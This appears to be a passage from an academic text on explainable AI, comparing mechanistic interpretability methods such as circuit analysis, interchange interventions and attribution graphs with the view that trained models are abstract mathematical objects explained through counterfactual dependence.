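In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. For example, the heart's chambers contract and its valves open and close, and the arrangement of these parts makes it pump blood in one direction. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's slogan for this approach, "explaining why by explaining how".

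Scientists usually don't know the relevant parts in advance. Mechanists describe three steps for finding them:

- Decomposition splits what the system does into smaller tasks, or the system into smaller parts.
- Localisation shows which part performs which task.
- Recomposition puts the parts back together, often in a computer simulation, to check that they produce the phenomenon.

A part of a mechanism can itself be a mechanism, as a muscle cell in the heart is, so explanations form levels. Researchers stop at the parts that their field accepts without further explanation, so a cardiologist doesn't need to explain the heart in terms of atoms.

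Describing a mechanism can correct misunderstandings that a correct rule about inputs and outputs does not. For instance, a description of a gas's molecules can correct a misunderstanding that remains after someone learns the ideal gas law.

Rabiza expects strict mechanists to object that a complete explanation must include physical details, but a neural network normally runs as a series of matrix multiplications, with no separate piece of hardware for each neuron. Rabiza replies that one can still give a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some of the physical structure. The missing details about the chip would seldom help.

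### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticize XAI researchers for using a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers match each tool to a particular kind of user and situation, and each tool gives a narrow kind of answer. Kästner and Crook accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations are useful in this way. But they think that combining such answers, however many there are, doesn't show how the whole system works, which people need to understand to predict what it will do in untested situations.

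One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict similar mistakes with other labels, which would matter if a system like CLIP scanned airport luggage for weapons. An interventionist could reply that the rule "a written label overrides the object" predicts the same mistakes. However, people can find that rule only if they think to test labels, and knowing about the neurons gives them a reason to do so.

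Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study complex networks as biologists study organisms. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks have learned. Their example of good work in the field is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves.

The researchers began with decomposition. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as those that responded to lines and those that responded to curves. For localisation, they traced the connections back from the curve neurons to the input. They found that filters for simple edges feed into early lines, which feed into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. To test the rival hypothesis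 that the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects, the researchers used artificial curves and found that the neurons responded whatever the colour or fill. Finally, one of them recomposed the mechanism by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences.

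This work is impressive, but it explains only one part of a classifier. Someone who asks why InceptionV1 called a particular photograph a banana also needs to know how the curves led to that label.

Some critics doubt the analogy with biology because neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of effort. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study because researchers know every weight and all the training data, and can perform any experiment with complete precision.

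### Testing a hypothesis by swapping values

Recomposition shows that a proposed mechanism could produce the behaviour, but the network may produce it in another way, just as the two loan programs produce the same behaviour in different ways. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test hypotheses more directly in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by changing values inside the network.

Suppose a network takes three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of units, and then adds the third. The test has three steps:

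1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the values of the chosen units. If the hypothesis is right, these values stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite those units with the recorded values.

If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

But a single swap is weak evidence. The next table shows what the output would be under several hypotheses, first with values from the run on 4, 5 and 6, then with values from a run on 4, 6 and 9.

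| What the units store | Values from 4, 5, 6 | Values from 4, 6, 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first and second | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of the second and third | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

The first swap gives 12 for any pair of numbers, because 4, 5 and 6 are each 3 more than 1, 2 and 3. The second swap distinguishes between the pairs. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every combination of two inputs, which here means a million combinations. They also require the same of the units that supposedly hold the third number. If everything matches, the simple procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network. That is, each of the procedure's variables can be assigned its own group of units so that changing the variable and changing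 its units always have corresponding effects.

The same test can distinguish the two loan programs. For our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, one program stores 2 × 10 = 20 and the other stores 30 − 10 = 20, so we can't tell from the stored value which program the lender uses. If we overwrite that value with the one from a neighbour who has an income of 60 and a debt of 15, the two programs give different scores. The first program stores 30 for the neighbour, so our applicant's score becomes 30 − 30 = 0. The second stores 45, so the score becomes 45 − 10 = 35.

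Researchers had often used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal values. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that information. Geiger and colleagues prove this with a simple network built to carry information that plays no causal role. An interchange intervention avoids the problem because it succeeds only if the units it tests affect the output.

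They also tried their method on a harder task, judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, while an older kind of network got 46%. The task's creators had labelled the examples with a tree-shaped procedure that compares small phrases first and then larger ones. The interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed this procedure, but showed no sign of it in the other network.

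Partial matches are common, so researchers measure the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a general theory, uses this share to measure how closely a hypothesis fits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) shows the difficulty with a real version of the adding task. It compares five hypotheses about GPT-2 small, a language model trained here to add three numbers. The hypotheses are that, at a given layer, the model has added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. A hypothesis that fits only some of the swaps doesn't explain how the model handles the rest, which may include the output that someone asks about.

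### Tracing one answer of a language model

Geiger and colleagues start from a hypothesized mechanism and look for it in the network. The right hypothesis is often hard to think of for a large language model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, work from the bottom up. They study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, using attribution graphs, which trace the steps between one prompt and one output.

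They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. They built the graph in four steps:

1. They trained a surrogate, which they call a replacement model. Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things. The surrogate has 30 million "features" in their place, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
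2. They ran the surrogate on the prompt. Wherever its values differed from the original model's, they added an error node to make up the difference. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
3. They drew a graph with active features as nodes, and calculated how much each one contributed to the others and to the output.
4. They removed the nodes and connections that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand.

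In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut parallel to this path, so the model both reasons in two steps and uses an association.

The graph describes the surrogate, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that were not capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". In contrastive terms, the results suggest that the "say a capital" features explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a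 capital, and that the "Texas" features explain why it wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

Some of these tests are more informative than others. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method of suppressing features guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features in earlier layers. They put more weight on changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee.

They found the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The surrogate also matches the original exactly only because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, these nodes are specific to the input, so the match holds for that input alone. An interventionist would also want to know what happens with other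 inputs.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. The first graphs took attention patterns as given, so they could not show why information moved from one word to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of these patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now has a version of the Dallas graph that includes interpretable parts for attention. This version uses a small open model and a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

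Other researchers have applied the method to new questions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone make graphs for popular open models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a model trained to reason writes "Wait" before it reconsiders, and finds that the largest contributions come from features that capture what the reasoning training changed. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, but each graph explains one internal feature at one step, not a whole image.

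Interpreting the graphs also takes less work now. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups the parts of a graph and describes them in words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for similar work, but its grouping method is still crude because it ignores each feature's layer and word, and how the features influence one another.

### When several mechanisms fit

Reading the model file answers Páez's worry about which weights a network has, but it doesn't solve a similar problem for mechanists. Several incompatible descriptions may fit the same weights.

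Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show this with a network that computes "exclusive or", which means that it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Output 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Output 1 if either is true.

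The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every correct answer without the rest, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps that fit the units' actual values, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. Next, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each one. They found 159 places that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

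No network had exactly one reading. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of places from 8 to 3,700.

The 85 circuits are less worrying than they sound, because a network can contain several circuits that are each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit that works alone is sufficient, but the intact network may not rely on it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 159 places, because for those the researchers swapped values in the intact network.

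Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That would satisfy many engineers, but it gives up much of what distinguishes the mechanist account, since a mechanist wants to know which process actually produced the output. Another option is stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify any omission.

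Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. On their account, any other explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's values at every layer, not only its outputs, which would rule out an explanation that invents intermediate steps. But the network in the experiment performs only one series of calculations for each input, and the rival readings all describe that series. Choosing between them also requires a reason to translate the units' values into logical steps in one way rather than another.

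It is unclear how far the result carries over to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn many more tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

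### Mechanisms too large to grasp, and parts that depend on the tool

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the mechanisms of their model. They call the diagrams they publish subjective simplifications. The full graph would have the same problem as the hundred-layer formula that Bob gave Alice, which was correct but no use to her.

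Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to follow every parameter. The same patterns often recur in a network, and an abstract description is enough for many purposes, as it was for the curve detectors. Where people lack concepts for what a network does, they can invent them, as biologists have always done. Their reply is reasonable, but the curve detectors were an easier case because people already had the concept of a curve.

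Even a good description may not suit the person who asks. Rabiza accepts that most mechanistic explanations take technical skill to follow, and suggests giving ordinary users a higher-level description. The work involved is another obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues report that when their method works, a trained person usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, and testing it can take longer. A bank could do that for a lawsuit, but probably not for every refusal. Kästner and Crook think the expense may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They add that requiring such slow, expensive research before a system is deployed could even be useful, because it would give politicians and the public time to respond.

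Another worry is that the parts researchers find may depend on the tools they use. Biologists can agree on what a cell is, but Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the worry about sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding features. Researchers who use one assume that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal values, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. They also choose how many features to look for. In one study that Rabiza describes, Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a smaller number would have given a coarser description of the layer.

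The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a measure of how much such tools can miss. In a well-known study by Marks and colleagues, the circuits that the researchers interpreted scored 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's performance on the task. Removing the uninterpreted error nodes from a main part of the model severely disrupted the model.

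The best reply is to look for the same mechanism with a different tool. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using the model's own neurons instead of learned features, and gets similar results. This agreement makes it less likely that the mechanism is an artifact of either tool. But it covers only one case study, on which the first tool had already succeeded.

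### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

Two research teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave mechanistic explanations of the same model that seemed valid but were mutually inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs standards for choosing between explanations.

They first set conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, give an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. The first condition excludes the software around the model, which includes the code that draws each word at random. A mechanistic explanation of the sentence "The old bridge crosses the canal" would therefore cover why the language model gave "canal" a probability of 0.2, but not why the random draw selected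 it.

Among explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer those with more explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. A central idea is compression. For the network that adds three digits, "add the first two, then add the third" replaces a list of answers for all 1,000 possible inputs. Brevity isn't enough, though, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

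Some of the virtues have mathematical definitions. *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation E is true. *Co-explanation* measures how much better E predicts the observations together than one at a time:

> co-explanation = log [ P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose E is only the claim that the lender treats identical applications identically and that approval and refusal are equally likely. Two identical applicants are both refused. Given E, each refusal has probability 1/2, and so does the pair. If the refusals were independent, the pair would have probability 1/4. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so the co-explanation is 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms.

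Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the quantity

> log (accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase this quantity. Suppose every applicant so far has signed in blue ink, and someone says that the lender refuses people who score below 20 and sign in blue ink. This explanation is not hard to vary, because deleting the condition about ink makes it simpler and no less accurate. The condition is superfluous, but someone would still have to submit an application signed in black to find out whether ink makes a difference.

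Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that research on circuits does well on accuracy and testable predictions, but poorly on unification. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and seldom ask which parts serve several tasks, or what general principles determine which circuits networks learn. Kitcher's account of explanation supports the same criticism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

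They are most hopeful about *compact proofs*, a method by Gross and colleagues that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee. Running the adding network on all 1,000 inputs proves how often it is right, but that proof is long and requires no insight. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to cover many inputs with one argument. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees, so explanations can be compared without relying on how plausible they sound. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

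These standards can eliminate poor explanations, but they may not be enough to choose between good ones. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not narrow the explanations in their experiments to one by simplicity, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a rival. Which explanation is simpler can also depend on how one counts steps. If the basic steps are "and", "or" and "not", the first procedure for "exclusive or" takes four steps and the second takes five. If "this but not that" also counts as one step, both take three.

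## The view that a model is a mathematical object without causes

Mechanists describe the parts of a network as acting on one another, and in 2022 Buijsman likewise used a causal theory to define explanation in XAI. Four years later, in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a trained model is an abstract mathematical object and that, strictly speaking, nothing inside it causes anything. On this view, an income of 30 and a debt of 10 give a score of 10 in much the same way as 7 and 5 give 12. If that is right, we should compare explanations of outputs with explanations in mathematics rather than in physics or biology.

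### A function and a specification

The first of Buijsman's two arguments starts from how textbooks introduce machine learning. They begin with inputs paired with known answers, then describe a procedure that looks for a function with a small error on those pairs. Several theorems show that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. XAI tools also rely on the function. A saliency map, for example, shows its derivatives. Buijsman concludes that people who ask about an output want to know how the function behaves rather than how a particular computer calculates it.

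On its own, this argument is weak. Astronomers also describe a planet's path with a function and use its derivative to find the planet's speed, but planets are not mathematical objects, and gravity pulls them. The comparison is imperfect, because if a planet strays from the predicted path, the astronomers have the wrong function, whereas if a server subtracts 20 from 30 and gets 12, the server has malfunctioned.

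The second argument builds on this difference. Machine-learning models are software, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing software is. Colburn called it a "concrete abstraction" in 1999, because programmers think of a program as something that could run on any machine, yet it always needs a language and hardware. Buijsman finds it hard to see how software could be both abstract and concrete, and prefers later accounts by Irmak, Turner and Duncan, who treat it as an abstract artefact. On their accounts, software is an artefact because people make it for a purpose, and abstract because it isn't identical with the copy on any computer. For Duncan, a program is a specification made up of instructions, which people can store in machine-readable form.

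Suppose the lender runs its formula on two servers, and a fault makes one of them return 12 instead of 10 for our applicant. We would say that the program gives 10 and that one server failed to run it properly. Destroying that server wouldn't destroy the program. So the program is not the server, and Buijsman infers that the causes in the server are not causes in the program. When Erasmus and colleagues describe causal processes and interactions in the mammogram network, they are describing a computer that runs the network.

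The argument works for trained models as well as hand-written programs, although nobody chose the weight of −2. A classifier that labels a dragonfly "banana" fails to do what its makers wanted, but the computer may still carry out every multiplication correctly. The model is distinct from the machine because the computer can also get a multiplication wrong.

However, the two arguments treat the model as different abstract objects. A program that doubles the debt and one that subtracts it twice compute the same function, but they are different specifications. If a model is just a function, it has no internal steps to explain, but if it is a specification, mechanists can still ask which steps it has.

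### Changing an input without causing anything

Buijsman wants to keep most of the interventionist account. Even without causes, the output depends on the input, and the trained function depends on the data and the optimisation procedure. Several philosophers, including Woodward, have extended the account from causes to other kinds of counterfactual dependence.

One of Buijsman's examples is facial recognition. Some systems were far more accurate for people with light skin than for people with dark skin, and researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. More representative data made the gap much smaller. This explains why the gap was so large rather than much smaller by describing what would have happened with other data.

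All four conditions in Woodward's definition of an intervention refer to causes, so Buijsman checks what remains of the definition if we remove those references. Suppose we change the applicant's income from 30 to 40.

1. The intervention has to set the variable. We consider a case in which the income is 40, and since we only stipulate this, nothing has to bring it about.
2. It has to work as a switch. In the case we are considering, the income no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, such as the applicant's employer.
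3. It has to affect the outcome only through that variable. This is guaranteed, because an input can affect the score only by way of the function. Similarly, a change to the data affects the function only by way of the optimisation procedure.
4. It has to be independent of anything that affects the outcome by another route. Here that means keeping the debt at 10. We couldn't simply pick a real applicant with an income of 40 from the lender's records, because people who earn more may also owe more.

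A change to a model's input can meet all four conditions, and more easily than a change to a plant's water supply, because there are no outside influences like rain to exclude.

Other accounts need similar adjustments. Mechanists could talk about "operations" on the input and on each layer instead of activities. Frans and Weber have adapted the mechanist account to mathematical proofs by replacing activities with difference-makers, but Buijsman thinks this leaves little to distinguish it from Woodward's account. Kitcher's account needs the least change, because a pattern of derivation doesn't have to mention causes. Salmon's causal-mechanical account fares worst, because it relies entirely on causal processes and interactions.

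### What if 13 were not prime?

Interventionists explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if something else had been changed, but mathematical facts could not have been different. No intervention could make 2 + 2 equal 5, for example. On some theories of counterfactuals, every statement that begins "if 2 + 2 were 5" is true because the supposition is impossible, so such statements could not explain anything.

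Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, try to make sense of these statements. Their main example is North American cicadas, some of which have 13-year life cycles and others 17-year ones. Ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas' predators have cycles too. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would regularly meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, whereas one with a 13-year cycle regularly meets only those with cycles of 1 and 13 years. So some cicadas seem to have a 13-year cycle partly because 13 is prime.

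To test this, Baron and colleagues ask what would have happened if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6. They answer in three steps:

1. Hold fixed the link between numbers and the cicadas' years, so that a 13-year cycle divides up in whatever way the number 13 does.
2. Change the factors of 13, and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as possible without contradiction. Since 2 × 6 is 12, they replace multiplication with a function that differs only in giving 13 for 2 and 6.
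3. Work out what follows. Predators with cycles of 2 and 6 years would now regularly meet the 13-year cicadas, so that cycle would no longer be the best one, and the cicadas would not have evolved it.

This procedure doesn't make every such statement true. For example, if 13 had the factors 19 and 23 instead, the cicadas would keep their cycle, because ecological conditions rule out predators with cycles that long.

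Some philosophers doubt that anyone can reason about the impossible. Baron and colleagues reply with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2017. Mathematicians could ask what would follow if it were true and if it were false, although one of the two cases was impossible.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020) extends the idea to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. For example, the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. If three consecutive numbers didn't have to include an even number, their product wouldn't always be divisible by 6. Buijsman adopts their definition, which uses both possible and impossible worlds. On this definition, "if A were true, B would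 be true" holds if some world where A and B are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and B is false.

Kasirzadeh (2021) raises three objections in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*: there is no clear way to avoid contradictions, there is sometimes nowhere to trace the effects of the change, and the exercise has no explanatory benefit. The cicada example illustrates the first problem. In the altered arithmetic, 2 × (2 × 3) is 2 × 6, which is 13, but (2 × 2) × 3 is 4 × 3, which is still 12. So we also have to give up the rule that it doesn't matter how we group the numbers in a product, along with every proof that uses it. Baron and colleagues think we need to remove only the contradictions that bear on the case. They compare this to asking what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock, which we answer without rewriting her whole life.

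Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, which is built on structural equations, has a related difficulty. In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) points out that mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so the definition treats everyone as already knowing them, and they can't be part of an explanation. The solution is again to allow impossible worlds. Halpern imagines someone looking at a 200-digit number that happens to be prime, who can reasonably think it might not be. An engineer with a network's weights and a photograph is in a similar position. The weights and the photograph determine the label, but the engineer won't know it until a computer calculates it.

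We rarely need impossible worlds to explain our applicant's score. "With an income of 40, the score would have been 20" describes a possible applicant under the same function, which already gives a score of 20 for an income of 40 and a debt of 10. "If the lender had counted debt only once" describes a different function that the lender could have used. We need impossible worlds only to ask what would have happened if the *same* function had given a different score for the same inputs. Most explanations of outputs therefore hold even if Kasirzadeh is right, which makes Buijsman's position easier to defend.

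### Which way the explanation goes

A more serious problem is that an equation can be read in both directions. Anyone who knows the score and the debt can calculate the income, and people can sometimes work out from a trained model what was in its training data. If explanation requires only that one thing depend mathematically on another, the score could explain the income. This is the flagpole problem again, but here we can't solve it by appealing to causes, as we do when we say that the pole causes the shadow.

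According to Buijsman, both Baron and colleagues and the philosophers Jansson and Saatsi answer that the dependence is definite in only one direction. An income of 30 and a debt of 10 fix the score. But there seems to be no single input that the applicant *would* have had if the score had been 20. The income and debt might have been 40 and 10, 30 and 5, or 34 and 7.

Counterfactual tools are designed to find one. Suppose we measure the distance between applicants by adding up the squared changes in income and debt, and look for the nearest applicant who scores exactly 20. If we lower the debt by t, the income has to be 20 + 2 × (10 − t) = 40 − 2t, which is 10 − 2t more than our applicant has. The squared distance is then

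> (10 − 2t)² + t² = 5t² − 40t + 100 = 5(t − 4)² + 20

This is smallest when t is 4, so the single nearest approved applicant has an income of 32 and a debt of 6. On this measure of closeness, if the score had been 20, the income would have been 32 and the debt 6. The same method gives an income of 33 and a debt of 4 for a score of 25. Every 5 points added to the score raise the income by 1 and lower the debt by 2, until the debt reaches zero. The score obviously doesn't explain what the applicant earns, yet this rule looks like the sort that interventionists count as an explanation, because it gives inputs for scores, covers many changed cases and fits the actual one.

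Working back from the score to the inputs gives an answer that depends on the choice of distance, whereas an income of 40 and a debt of 10 give a score of 20 on any measure. But this difference is not why the income explains the score. Suppose another lender ignores debt and scores people by subtracting 20 from their income. A score of 10 then means an income of 30 on any measure, so the income and the score each determine the other. Even so, the income explains the score and not the reverse.

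Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that several accounts of this type fail to explain why explanations have a direction. Buijsman describes two of the criticisms. In the first, a rock breaks a window. If the window had not broken, presumably nobody would have thrown the rock, because that takes fewer changes to the world than making the glass bulletproof. So even in an ordinary causal case, there can be a definite answer when we reason in the wrong direction, from effect to cause. In the second, a mother divides 23 strawberries among three children, giving them 7 each and keeping the 2 left over. We can calculate the original number from the result (3 × 7 + 2 = 23) as easily as the result from the original number.

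Buijsman's own solution relies on the order in which software executes. Developers need the data before they can run the optimisation procedure, and the model needs the input before it can compute an output. If we write out every loop in full, no line of a program can use a value that a later line computes. Changing the income while the program runs therefore changes the score, but overwriting the score does not change the income.

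For an earlier value to explain a later one, the later value must also depend on it. A program can read the income before the debt without the income explaining the debt. Even with this added condition, the solution works only if the model is a specification, because a function has no order of execution. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Buijsman's first argument, which treats the model as a function.

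Buijsman allows that the direction of explanation may come from causation in the computers that run the program. But if those causes are why income explains score and not the reverse, the explanation starts to look causal. A better reply would be that the instructions already give the direction. "Score := Income − 2 × Debt" specifies how to compute a score from an income and a debt, even if nobody ever runs it.

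Philosophers have suggested other sources for the direction of non-causal explanations. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, traces the direction to the wider theory in which someone offers the explanation. Lange thinks the source may differ between explanations, and Buijsman agrees.

### When the outcome could not have been otherwise

The strawberries also illustrate what Lange calls explanation by constraint. If the mother tries to divide the 23 strawberries evenly among the three children without cutting any, she will fail whatever method she uses, because 3 doesn't divide 23. We can therefore explain her failure without describing anything she did.

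The loan model has constraints too. Suppose someone with an income of 15 asks why the lender refused them. A debt can't be less than zero, so their score can't be more than 15, and the lender refuses everyone below 20. This explains the refusal without mentioning how much they owe.

Buijsman's main example is a theorem about fairness that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2016. They imagine a test that estimates how likely each person is to be a carrier of some disease, where more women than men are carriers. We might want a fair test to meet three conditions:

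- The estimates are not systematically too high or too low for either sex.
- Healthy women and healthy men get the same average estimate.
- Women and men who are carriers get the same average estimate.

The theorem says that no test can meet all three, apart from a few special cases. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men are carriers. By the first condition, the average estimate must be 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men. By the other two, carriers of both sexes have the same average estimate, a, and healthy people of both sexes have the same average estimate, b. So

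> women: 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4
>
> men: 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means the test is always certain and always right. Any imperfect test fails at least one of the three conditions. If women and men were equally likely to be carriers, the two equations would be the same, and an imperfect test could meet all three.

Suppose a team has trained a test whose estimates are accurate on average for each sex, but healthy women get higher estimates than healthy men. Each time the team retrains the test, one of the three conditions fails again. The theorem explains this better than any account of the training data or the hardware could, because the same thing would happen with any imperfect test. However, the theorem does not explain why this test's estimates differ by sex among healthy people and not among carriers. The team has to look at how it built the test to explain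 that.

The order of execution can't give this explanation a direction, because the theorem isn't about any particular program. Buijsman considers whether a more general notion, *grounding*, could give both kinds of explanation their direction. On one version, we explain more complex concepts by simpler ones. But a model's output is often no more complex than its inputs. A score, for example, is not a more complex concept than an income. Buijsman therefore concludes that the two kinds of explanation get their direction in different ways.

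Another of Buijsman's examples is now mainly of historical interest. Deep networks often have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they do well on new cases. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried to explain this with the *information bottleneck*, a trade-off between how much a method retains about its inputs and how well it predicts. They observed that a network first accumulated information about its inputs, then discarded much of it while keeping what it needed for its predictions. Buijsman treats the trade-off as a constraint and adds the counterfactual that, if networks had not discarded this information, they would have memorised far more irrelevant detail.

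In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues cast doubt on that counterfactual. They found that the second phase depended on the mathematical function that each unit applied to its input. Networks with the most widely used function had no such phase, yet they could still do well on new cases. The trade-off applies to every method of prediction, including those that do badly on new cases, so it can't explain on its own why deep networks do well.

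### The case for causes

A clerk typed the applicant's figures, 30 and 10, into a particular computer on a particular day, current flowed through its chips, and a refusal appeared on the screen. The refusal was an event, and events normally have causes. If, as Buijsman holds, nothing in an abstract model causes anything, the model can't have been one of the refusal's causes.

The two sides may therefore be explaining different things. One is the mathematical fact that the function gives a score of 10 for an income of 30 and a debt of 10, which was true before the lender existed. The other is the lender's refusal of this applicant on Tuesday, which is not a mathematical fact. "Why am I getting this output for these inputs?" could be about either, but most people who have just been refused a loan are asking about the refusal.

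A causal explanation doesn't have to mention electric currents, so Buijsman can't dismiss it by replying that the applicant isn't interested in them. "The pigeon pecked because the patch was red" is a causal explanation even though it leaves out the pigeon's nerves. Likewise, "the computer had an income of 30 on record" describes a physical state of the computer without giving the details, and changing that state would change what appears on the screen.

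Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that the whole field is looking for causes. Suppose a model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, although he has no outward symptoms. Because the treatment could be dangerous, he and his doctor ask why, but the company that licenses the software replies only that the model is very accurate. Watson thinks they want an explanation that meets Woodward's requirements. They could look for a medically similar patient with a different diagnosis, or run the model on altered versions of Jack's data. If lowering only the heart rate removes the diagnosis, then his heart rate is causally responsible for the model's prediction. Watson finds the same reasoning behind rules, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, and notes that Wachter and colleagues appeal to David Lewis's theory of causation.

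This is a good description of what the tools do, but it doesn't refute Buijsman, who agrees that many of them show what the output would have been for other inputs. For Watson, an explanation is causal if it meets Woodward's requirements. If mathematical dependence can fit the same pattern, as Buijsman thinks, finding that pattern in every tool doesn't show that models have causes.

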